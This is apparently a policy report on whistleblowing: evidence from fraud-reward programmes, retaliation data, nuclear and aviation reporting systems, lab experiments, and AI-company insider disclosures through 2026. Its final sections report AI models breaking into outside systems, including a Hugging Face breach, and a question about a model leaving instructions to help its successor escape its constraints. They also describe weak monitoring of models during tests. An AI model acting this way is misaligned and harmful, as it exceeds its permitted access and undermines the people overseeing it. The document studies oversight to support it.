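*The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,133 SEC and Justice Department actions over false financial reporting between 1978 and 2012, 145 of which involved a whistleblower complaint. After adjusting for the seriousness of the violation and the type of company, it found that company penalties averaged about $77 million more in those cases and prison sentences almost 22 months longer. It estimated that whistleblowers accounted for $16.9 billion of the $79.5 billion in total penalties.

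Insiders may be more likely to speak up about the worst frauds, which would bring heavier penalties anyway. Call and colleagues used a second statistical method to address this and got a larger estimate, 27.5% of all penalties, but no method can fully adjust for what an insider knew and the researchers did not. The published version, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), describes whistleblower involvement only as "associated with" higher penalties. The sample also excludes tips that didn't lead to an enforcement action, so it can't show how often tips are worth pursuing.

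Regulators opened proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved, but enforcement took about ten months longer in total. This may be because a tip lets investigators start earlier but also gives them more to investigate.

Disclosure may also change how companies behave afterwards. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* found that companies facing whistleblower allegations misreported their finances less than comparable companies for at least two years beyond the year of the allegation. According to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, the sample was 317 public companies whose employees had complained of retaliation to the labour department between 2003 and 2010, so it omits insiders who were not punished. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, if employees tend to complain when misreporting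 is at its worst.

The existence of a programme may itself deter fraud. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* describes research by Berger and Lee on the F-score, which estimates the probability of fraud from a company's accounts. After the SEC's programme began to apply, scores fell by up to 22% at companies that had not been subject to state whistleblower laws. Fraud cannot be observed directly, so a lower score suggests less fraud but does not prove it.

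### Paying for tips

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the US government and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where such suits are most common, and 14% in other industries. They found no effect from the protections that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees of public companies in 2002. The contrast suggests that protection alone may not produce more tips, though the sample had only about two years of data after that law.

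*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides a better test of whether money matters. It uses more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits from 1994 to 2012 to compare parts of the country where three appeals court decisions made suing more profitable with the rest. After the decisions, the courts bound by them received 6.9% more suits than the others. The Justice Department also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit in those courts and joined or settled a slightly larger share, which suggests that the extra suits were not mostly meritless. Employees were no less likely to report internally first.

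Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with similar coworkers at the same companies. Whistleblowers' incomes, estimated from their neighbourhoods, were 7% to 9% lower up to ten years later, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The expected reward was about $140,000, but that is an average. Most whistleblowers presumably got nothing, since only 30% of the suits settled, according to a 2019 draft by Dey and colleagues.

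The SEC has paid for tips since Congress created its programme in 2010. If a tip leads to penalties above $1 million, the whistleblower receives 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it received about 27,000 whistleblower tips that year, about 12,000 of them from two people. The same two people sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 24,980 tips received the year before, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen. The total therefore rose by about 8%, while tips from everyone else rose by more than a third.

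The SEC paid 48 people just over $60 million in fiscal 2025 and turned down 275 others. In fiscal 2026, which ended in September, it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million (Smoak 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). A few large awards account for much of these totals. Partway through fiscal 2026, three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million paid by then, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Awards Reach Historic Low in Award Size*. Awards come years after the tips, so dividing one year's awards by that year's tips does not give a success rate.

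The SEC (2026) reported that it had obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026 and returned about $731 million to more than 250,000 investors. These totals cover all its cases, whether or not an insider helped. The descriptions of individual awards give more detail on what insiders contribute. One whistleblower explained complicated transactions to SEC staff, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas. The SEC made no payment because it had collected nothing in the case by the time it ruled on the award.

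### Sorting the tips

Any open channel receives many more reports than it can investigate. Suppose a regulator gets 1,000 reports, of which 20 are serious. Its staff screen them all, catching 90% of the serious ones and wrongly passing 10% of the rest. They send forward 18 serious reports and 98 others, so about one in six of the reports that pass is serious. The 884 reports they set aside include two serious ones.

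Small changes in the assumptions have large effects:

| Assumption | Reports that go forward | Serious reports among them | Share that is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 116 | 18 | 16% |
| Twice as many reports, still 20 serious | 216 | 18 | 8% |
| Staff wrongly pass 5% instead of 10% | 67 | 18 | 27% |
| 10% of the 1,000 reports are serious | 180 | 90 | 50% |

If a reward or publicity campaign doubles the number of reports without adding any serious ones, investigators have nearly twice the work for the same result. Dey and colleagues' findings suggest that rewards under the False Claims Act brought in serious reports too, but the Act requires the person to file a lawsuit, which discourages casual complaints.

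The example also shows that a low confirmation rate is poor evidence against a programme. The one described would confirm at most 18 reports in 1,000 even though it mostly works as it should. A programme that rejected nearly every good report could publish the same rate. The only way to tell them apart is to recheck a sample of the rejected reports.

### How often retaliation complaints succeed

Retaliation complaints differ from other reports because the complainant is asking for a remedy, not warning of a danger. In the United States, most private-sector complaints go to the labour department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the whistleblower provisions of more than 20 laws. OSHA's *Data and Statistics* lists 2,309 new cases in fiscal 2023 under the main workplace safety law and 106 under Sarbanes-Oxley.

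Few complainants win their cases. A Bloomberg BNA study cited in National Law Review's *OSHA Sets Record Whistleblower Investigations* found that only 41% of complaints filed under the safety law from 2011 to 2013 passed the initial screening. OSHA has typically ruled for the employee in around 2% of the cases it closes, and perhaps another fifth end in a settlement. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly found that in the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley cases, employees won 3.6% at the investigation stage and 6.5% of the appeals.

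The Pentagon inspector general's office, which handles reprisal complaints from service members and contractors' employees, closes most of them without a full investigation. According to its reports to Congress, it has tended to uphold roughly a tenth to a fifth of those it fully investigates, so the share of all complaints upheld is much smaller.

These rates do not measure how many of the original disclosures were true. An employee can be right about the problem and still fail to prove why they were fired, as happened to Ernest Fitzgerald. The rates also combine weak claims with strong ones that the agency lacked the staff or evidence to pursue. But they are discouraging, and an employee deciding whether to rely on the law would reasonably consider them.

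Some regulators have no power to pay for tips or protect the people who send them. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, compared four federal agencies. The SEC can pay for tips and take action over retaliation. The Federal Trade Commission asks the public for tips about fraud and scams but can offer only confidentiality.

### Nuclear power: allegations alongside inspectors

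The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has both resident inspectors and a formal programme for allegations, its term for unverified claims of a safety problem or wrongdoing. Workers can call a hotline, write, or speak to the inspector at their plant. A review board of NRC staff then decides how serious the matter would be if true. The NRC may inspect, pass suspected deliberate wrongdoing to its investigators, or ask the company to look into the problem and report back. It then writes to the person who made the allegation with its conclusion.

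Asking the company to investigate a complaint saves the regulator work, but it can reveal who complained, and it leaves the company to examine itself. The NRC therefore tries to avoid doing this when it might expose the person or when the complaint is about the company's managers. Retaliation claims go to the labour department, though the NRC can separately fine a company for punishing a worker who raised a safety concern.

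Events at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut tested this arrangement. In 1992 George Galatis, a plant engineer, noticed that workers moved Unit 1's entire core of hot fuel into a storage pool at each refuelling. The plant's safety analysis treated full-core transfers as an exception and assumed that only about a third of the core would normally be moved. Workers were also moving the fuel too soon. *Time* magazine reported in a March 1996 cover story that the rules required a wait of 250 hours after shutdown, and that the plant had sometimes waited only 65. This saved expensive days offline but put more heat into the pool than its cooling system was designed to handle.

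Galatis spent almost two years pressing his managers before he went to the NRC, and in 1995 he joined a formal petition against the plant. The NRC's inspector general found that agency staff had known about the full-core transfers for years. They had not realised that the practice departed from the plant's licence, or had not checked. Resident inspectors could watch the fuel being moved, but only someone who had read the safety analysis could see the problem.

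The immediate danger is debatable. Other plants also moved whole cores, and the NRC approved the practice at Unit 1 in November 1995, after the company submitted a new analysis. The NRC then looked further and made a more serious discovery, that the plant's documents no longer matched its actual operation in many other ways. All three reactors were shut by the end of March 1996, and the NRC required a vote of its commissioners before any could restart. It also ordered the company to hire an independent team to monitor how it treated employees who raised concerns. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never did.

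The Millstone case meets the first two conditions drawn from the intelligence and defence cases, since the NRC could demand records and the company needed the NRC's permission to operate. It also suggests that an overseer with people on site may still need insiders.

### Aviation: reporting without punishment

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began after a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

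The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA has aviation expertise but no power to punish pilots.

NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew about things that went wrong. At least two analysts, usually retired pilots or controllers, read each report and may phone the sender for details. NASA then removes the names and returns the identifying strip of the form to the sender as proof of reporting. It alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and puts many of the anonymised reports in a public database.

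In return for a report to NASA within ten days, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspension if it later discovers the violation by another route, though it may still record it. Other conditions also apply. For example, the violation must have been accidental, and the person must have had no other violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

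NASA warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. A rise in reports might mean more near-misses, or just that more pilots have heard of the scheme. NASA also cannot investigate an airline or order a repair. The system is much better at finding a confusing chart or a badly designed switch than a manager who knows about the switch and conceals the problem.

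### What carries over to AI

The engineer whose manager left her test results out of a report needs something like the NRC's programme, because someone has to obtain the logs and question the manager. If she had instead accidentally given a model permissions it should not have had, the aviation system would suit her better. She would have a reason to report quickly, and other developers could learn from the mistake without knowing who made it. Anyone designing the AI reporting programme proposed for the Pentagon would have to decide which of these problems it should solve.

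The fraud programmes are harder to copy. Fraud has a legal definition, so an investigator knows what to prove, and it involves money that can be recovered to fund the reward. Many AI dangers have neither. A suppressed test result may break no law, and the regulator may recover nothing even if the tip prevents a disaster, in which case a reward set as a percentage of the recovery would be zero. A legislature could set fixed payments instead, but someone would then have to decide how much a warning was worth when the harm never happened. One exception is an AI contractor that lies to the government about its product to get paid, which the False Claims Act could already cover.

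The NRC could act on Galatis's complaint partly because the plant had a licence and a numerical safety analysis. An AI regulator could judge an insider's claim much more easily if the developer had committed in advance to something measurable, such as keeping specified monitoring tools on during internal use.

Hundreds of thousands of people can report to NASA, so removing a name usually hides the sender. At a frontier developer, only a dozen people may have seen a given result, so a description of it could identify the source even without a name. An AI regulator would also probably receive dozens of reports a year, not thousands. At the 2% rate in the worked example, 50 reports would include one serious one. The regulator's staff could read every report and phone every sender back, so screening would matter less than having someone on staff who could understand the answers.

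## Why insiders speak or stay silent

Reporting programmes record the people who contact them, so their figures are of little use for studying those who saw misconduct and kept quiet. Economists have studied silence by setting up small-scale misconduct in a laboratory, where they know exactly who saw it. The US government has surveyed its own employees about silence since 1980.

### Protection brings more true reports and more false ones

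*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) reports on a game with 600 participants, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg. Each group had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could break a rule to earn more at the bystander's expense. The employee saw what the employer did and could ask the prosecutor to investigate. Investigating cost the prosecutor money and paid off only if the employer was guilty. The employer could then dismiss the employee, and a dismissed employee earned nothing for that round. Half the employees were less productive than their likely replacements, so employers had a reason to dismiss them whether or not they reported.

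In the version of the game without protection, employers dismissed 30% of the productive employees who reported and 1% of those who did not, even though a replacement was worth less to them. In another version, employers could not dismiss anyone who had reported.

| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
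| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees who reported misconduct that had not happened | 14% | 38% |
| Less productive employees who reported misconduct that had not happened | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |

Protection led employees to file more true reports, but many also filed false ones to guard against being fired. The share of reports that were true fell from 71% to 58%, and prosecutors became less willing to act on them. The rough share of misconduct that was both reported and investigated, calculated by multiplying the two rates, fell from 60% to 58% for productive employees and from 71% to 63% for the others. Employers broke the rule at least as often as before.

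A stricter version, which protected employees only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct, led to far fewer false reports than protecting everyone who reported, and to less misconduct. But employees in the game always knew whether the employer had broken the rule, which weakens the case for a strict law. The engineer who saw a model switch off its monitor doesn't know whether those runs were a fluke. If the law protected her only when she turned out to be right, she would bear the risk of an honest mistake and might reasonably keep quiet. False reports would also be less of a burden on an AI regulator that had only dozens of reports to check each year.

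### Rewards, fines and public opinion

Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, compared several ways of getting people to report wrongdoing. Their 505 participants played in groups of five, each starting with 100 points. One player could take 40 points from another and share them equally with a third, leaving the other two unaffected. One of the two unaffected players did not know about the transfer. Any other player could give up 6 points to tell that player, who could then deduct points from the wrongdoer. The table shows the share of players willing to report, by how the transfer affected them.

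| | Gained | Unaffected | Lost | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 12% | 18% | 71% | 33% |
| Instruction to report, with no penalty | 47% | 41% | 76% | 55% |
| Reward of 10 points | 44% | 88% | 100% | 77% |
| Reward of 50 points | 78% | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| Fine of 10 points for silence | 87% | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| Fine of 50 points for silence | 94% | 89% | 100% | 94% |

Each figure in the first three columns is based on only 15 to 18 people, so small differences mean little. Fines worked best, but Schmolke and Utikal doubted that this would carry over to real enforcement. The experimenters knew who had stayed silent, but a regulator cannot fine anyone for hiding misconduct it has never heard of. A reward avoids this problem because the insider comes forward to claim it. The instruction alone raised reporting from 33% to 55% at almost no cost.

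The players who gained from the misconduct most closely resemble employees who own shares in their company. Without an incentive, they stayed silent about as often as the unaffected players, so a stake in the misconduct did not silence people who would otherwise have spoken. But a small reward persuaded 88% of the unaffected players to report and only 44% of those who had gained. A stake seems mainly to increase the reward needed to get someone to report.

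Speaking out could cost an employee of a frontier developer a lot of money. Suppose an engineer holds unvested equity worth $2 million and sees a one-in-ten chance that reporting would cost her all of it. Her expected loss is $200,000, more than the average reward of about $140,000 that Dey and colleagues calculated for False Claims Act cases. A law that treats cancelling equity as retaliation would reduce her expected loss, to the extent that she trusts it. But the law would not help if her disclosure delayed a product and the company's value fell. A 5% fall would cost her $100,000 even if nobody retaliated.

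*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) added loyalty and public opinion. Its 471 participants were students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some were put in teams of three, which first solved puzzles for shared earnings. One member then became the manager and could break the law to double the team's fund, at the expense of six players who represented the public. The other two members gained from this, and each had to decide whether to report it if it happened. Reporting cost $2.50, and in some sessions it also earned a $5 reward. In some sessions the public could send a smiling or frowning face to the person who reported, and in some the public knew that the manager's crime had cost it money.

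About a third of the employees were willing to report. When the public did not know of its losses, the reward raised reporting from 19% to 59%. Reporting was lower when the public could respond with faces, at 9% without the reward and 40% with it. When the public did know of its losses, 57% of employees reported if there were both faces and a reward, against 18% to 23% in the other three versions. Butler and colleagues had not expected the reward to fail when the public knew but could not respond, and they could only guess at the reason. With about 26 employees in each version, that result may be due to chance.

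The people a suppressed test result might affect don't know about it, so an engineer deciding whether to disclose it cannot count on their approval and may expect others to see her only as disloyal.

### What a game among students can show

The participants had very little to lose. Reporting cost 30 euro cents in Schmolke and Utikal's game. Dismissal in the Hamburg game cost about €2.70, and only if that round was one of the three, out of thirty, that counted for payment. The real whistleblowers Dey and colleagues studied were still earning less up to ten years later. The games were also anonymous and over within hours, so nobody had to work next to the person they had reported.

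The games are therefore better for comparing rules, and their percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts of how many engineers would speak up. The games also let researchers count unreported misconduct and false reports, which a regulator can rarely do. Surveys that ask people what they would do in an imaginary case have a different weakness, since research cited by Schmolke and Utikal found only a weak link between intending to report and actually reporting.

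An effect can even reverse outside the laboratory. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan education ministry to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance, and offered some of them money for reporting absences. The offer could reduce reporting, which Fiorin attributed to a moral aversion to taking money for harming others. The employees' reports could get a colleague punished, whereas the students in the games could hurt a stranger's score.

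### What federal employees report

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal and retaliation, has asked them about wrongdoing for more than four decades. Its *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) found that 55% of the people identified as the source of a report of wrongdoing in 1980 believed that nothing had happened to them as a result, while about 11% said they had received credit for it.

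In both the 1980 survey and a second one in 1983, roughly 70% of employees who knew of illegal or wasteful activity had not reported it. Their most common reason was that they thought nobody would correct the problem. Fear of reprisal was a less common reason, but the share of silent employees who cited it rose from about a fifth in 1980 to more than a third in 1983, despite the 1978 ban on reprisals.

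The 2010 survey went to 71,970 employees, and 58% responded. The Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) reported that 11.1% had personally seen or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, down from 17.7% in 1992. Those who had were slightly more likely to report the activity than in 1992. Respondents said that saving lives would influence them more than any punishment or reward for themselves, and that whether the agency would act mattered more than fear of the consequences. People may prefer to give reasons that reflect well on them, but the second answer is consistent with the reasons for silence in the 1980s.

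These surveys are mostly about waste. Badly managed programmes accounted for 39% of the most serious wrongdoing that respondents had seen in 2010, while dangers to public health or safety accounted for under 5%. The warnings an AI regulator would most want are therefore a small part of the evidence.

About a third of the people identified as the source of a report in 2010 said they had experienced reprisal or threats of it. The figure was about the same in 1992, before Congress strengthened the law in 1994. Some of what employees counted as reprisal may not meet the legal definition, but the stronger law does not seem to have made them feel safer.

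The Board's 2021 survey sampled just over 100,000 employees in 27 agencies, according to its *2021 Merit Principles Survey Methodology and Materials*. The Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) reports that 6.5% of respondents had experienced or seen retaliation for whistleblowing, down from 14.3% in 2016. This percentage is not comparable with the one-third figure because it covers all respondents, most of whom had nothing to report. The law also requires agencies to tell employees who sign non-disclosure agreements that they may still report wrongdoing. In 2021, fewer of these employees remembered being told this than in 2016. The right to report cannot affect an employee's decision if she does not know she has it. Some AI companies have also used restrictive agreements.

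### Thirty people who spoke

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker recorded 58 facts about each from interviews and press reports. Many of their results are ranges. The lower figure counts only documented cases, and the higher figure adds cases where the sources were unclear.

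At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, though often alongside others. A grudge played a part in at least 33% of the cases and money in 27%. Only four people used a process that could have paid them, so the cases are weak evidence on whether rewards work. Because whistleblowers and reporters both have reasons to stress noble motives, Beri and Baker tried to correct for this bias by comparing several accounts of each case and looking at colleagues who had kept quiet.

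Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the 30 whistleblowers. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing hurt the careers of 43% to 57% but helped those of 17% to 30%. Half first reported inside the organisation and half outside it, while at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. A regulator would therefore hear from many insiders only after an internal report had failed.

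Only four of the 30 people (13%) sought anonymity. Beri and Baker attributed this partly to their sample, because a case with a named hero makes a better news story. They also acknowledged that the sample was small and included only people whose disclosures succeeded. Since everyone in it spoke, it cannot show what separates those who speak from those who don't. The high rate of retaliation may also reflect how cases become famous.

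### Which barriers a law can remove

Of the barriers to speaking out, legal protection addresses dismissal most directly. An employee with a good claim can get her job back or receive compensation, and a statute can extend these remedies to equity. But they come late, and few complainants win.

Loyalty is harder to legislate for, because a court can reinstate an engineer who speaks out but cannot make her colleagues trust her. Social pressure deterred at least 47% of the people in Beri and Baker's sample, slightly more than fear of retaliation did (43%). They expected the social consequences to be serious in AI, because the industry is small and tight-knit and the engineer may meet the same people at her next employer.

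Insiders may be more willing to speak if somebody asks them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examined having outsiders check whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. They listed self-censorship by employees as an obstacle, but also noted that employees may tell a reviewer things they have not told senior management. An engineer who answers an inspector's question probably feels less disloyal than one who writes to the regulator unprompted. The effect of instruction alone in Schmolke and Utikal's game also suggests that prompting helps. Regular interviews, or a legal duty to report certain events, might therefore bring in information from people who would never come forward on their own.

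Legal protection also does little for an insider who doubts her own judgement. Many laws protect anyone with a reasonable belief, but she may not know whether hers is reasonable, and asking a colleague could reveal that she is considering disclosure. Beri and Baker recommended that an AI whistleblower office include an advice service for such cases. The service would need staff who understand the technology and can hear confidential details.

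Finally, an insider may expect, perhaps rightly, that nothing will happen if she reports. In a second experiment, with 364 participants, Schmolke and Utikal varied whether the player who received the report had gained or lost from the misconduct. Recipients who had lost deducted an average of 73 points from the wrongdoer, while those who had gained deducted 8. Among the victims of the misconduct, 76% were willing to report to a recipient who had also lost, but 41% to one who had gained. Managers whose bonuses depend on a product launch are in a similar position to the recipients who gained. Another laboratory study, *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), warned that internal channels can do harm where companies punish misconduct only mildly.

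A ban on retaliation does not change what happens to the report. An AI regulator could tell each person who reports a concern what it concluded, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. It could also publish how many reports led it to demand records or order a change, so that employees could judge whether speaking up was worth the risk.

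## What AI company employees have disclosed since 2024

Since 2024, people at AI companies have signed open letters, resigned in public, talked to reporters and complained to a federal regulator. They mostly offered warnings and opinions, but they also disclosed some new facts that an overseer could check, such as the wording of a contract or an account of an unapproved test. Nearly all of these facts concern OpenAI, perhaps because it has behaved worse than its rivals, or only because its former employees have talked more.

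### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. The company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. He refused, even though he risked losing equity he had already earned, which was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth.

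The news site Vox published the terms in May. The promise lasted for life, and signers could not admit it existed. An overseer who heard no complaints from former staff therefore could not tell whether they were content or bound to silence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause allowing it. Vox then published company documents that contained such a clause and carried his signature. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI was releasing former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

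In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that one or more whistleblowers had alleged to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive any reward for a tip. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing such reports. The complaint was plausible even though OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, because in 2023 the SEC had fined a privately held energy company $225,000 over separation agreements with a similar waiver. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The SEC does not normally confirm investigations, so outsiders cannot tell what it did with the complaint.

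### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks of advanced AI. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress concerns about risk, to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to allow open criticism that did not reveal trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public with confidential information after other channels had failed.

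Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for calling OpenAI reckless without offering many details. That was a fair description of the letter, which mentioned no incident. The signatories answered that confidentiality agreements prevented them from being specific, and the Vox documents made that easier to believe.

Kokotajlo did tell the *New York Times* that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of OpenAI's GPT-4, without first getting approval from the safety board that the two companies had set up to review such releases. Microsoft denied it. After the article appeared, the company looked again and confirmed that the tests had used the early model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. This is the sort of case Bommasani and colleagues worried about, and it had gone unreported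 for more than a year.

Two months later Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of human-level AI, and that its communications and lobbying staff had more and more say over what was appropriate to publish. A regulator that relied on published research would want to know this. But it was one former employee's impression, and a regulator could test it only by comparing drafts with what was published.

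### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said in an interview that he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI, with the sensitive parts removed, to get their comments. He also said that OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for sending the board a memo that argued the company was badly protected against theft by foreign governments. According to him, OpenAI said the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again.

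OpenAI said that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised internally did not lead to his dismissal. The blogger thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that the details come from Aschenbrenner alone.

The memo went to the company's own board, so no outside overseer learned of it at the time. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the incident, that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology. Executives had told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no government ties, and no customer data was involved. Their judgement may have been reasonable, but nobody outside the company could review it for more than a year.

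### A letter to two attorneys general

NBC DFW reported in 2025 that former OpenAI employees, Nobel laureates, law professors and others had sent a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt the company's restructuring. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, and the group argued that turning it into a for-profit company would subvert its charitable purpose. Nisan Stiennon, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, said the company might one day build technology that "could get us all killed". The letter was mainly a legal argument and revealed little that the attorneys general could not have found elsewhere.

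The attorneys general who received it had unusual leverage, though, because OpenAI could hardly restructure over their objection. In October 2025 they allowed a revised plan on conditions that included keeping the nonprofit in control. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over the same issue, and many civil society groups were also pressing the attorneys general, so the former employees deserve only part of the credit.

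### Objections and resignations in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, one of its top safety executives. According to CNN (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported the next month that she had opposed, inside the company, an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. KFGO reported that OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". In the same week a researcher resigned over the company's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, and wrote in a newspaper essay that she feared it could be used to manipulate people. Both women objected to product decisions that OpenAI had already announced.

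In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of "pacing", or deliberately slowing, the automated development of AI. The signatories disclosed no incident, but their number showed legislators that the worry extended beyond a few disaffected employees. Such a letter can't show what share of the staff agreed or how many declined to sign.

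Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote on X that the developers of AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He added that he had heard executives and senior researchers express fear in private, though they chose milder words for the press. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

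Coxon's claim about what colleagues said in private was easier to check than his forecast, because a legislator could question those colleagues under oath. He also had less reason to exaggerate than a current employee might. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left two months before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate, not fake. But he described no specific test, incident or decision. Fortune's reporter complained that such posts leave the public anxious and "unsure what to do next", and a regulator would have been similarly unsure how to act.

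David Robinson, Joe Benton and Josh Engels also resigned publicly that year.

Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators embedded access to the company's systems. Altman said OpenAI would match the promise. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The companies were also disclosing a series of incidents in which their models had broken into outside systems, including government websites. The most serious, the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face, had contributed to Coxon's decision to resign. The incidents probably explain both his resignation and much of the companies' response, so the timing alone does not show that his post prompted it.

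In October Coxon testified at a hearing of the New York City Council, which was considering several AI proposals. Former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke. Izaguirre (2026) reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that Coxon told the Council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the Council that safety was a priority, but Stan (2026) reported in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* that they could not quantify the worst-case risk. That admission, which the companies made under questioning, may have been the most useful thing the Council heard, though a city council has little authority over how anyone trains a model.

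### The warnings missing from OpenAI's reply to Congress

According to a *New York Times* report of 29 September, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Neither testing the models nor inspecting the servers would have revealed this fact about the executives' decision.

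When the newspaper story appeared, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had been questioning OpenAI since August. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the first round, which included a question about whether one model had left instructions to help the next escape its constraints. OpenAI replied on 31 August, and two days later Casar said that neither its answer nor Anthropic's was transparent enough (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). After the newspaper story, he could also see that OpenAI's reply had left out the employees' warnings.

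Senator Ervin was in the same position with the Army's letter in 1970, but he could threaten to seek subpoena power. Casar's party was in the minority, and Stanciuc noted that only the Speaker of the House, a Republican, could arrange for the chief executives to testify under oath.

On 29 October, OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the Hugging Face breach, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that the two employees were worried about the right thing, but it doesn't prove that better monitoring in the spring would have worked, because engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what it has to catch.

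### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently. The third employee dismissed, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager who had coined the term "pacing", according to a letter the three wrote.

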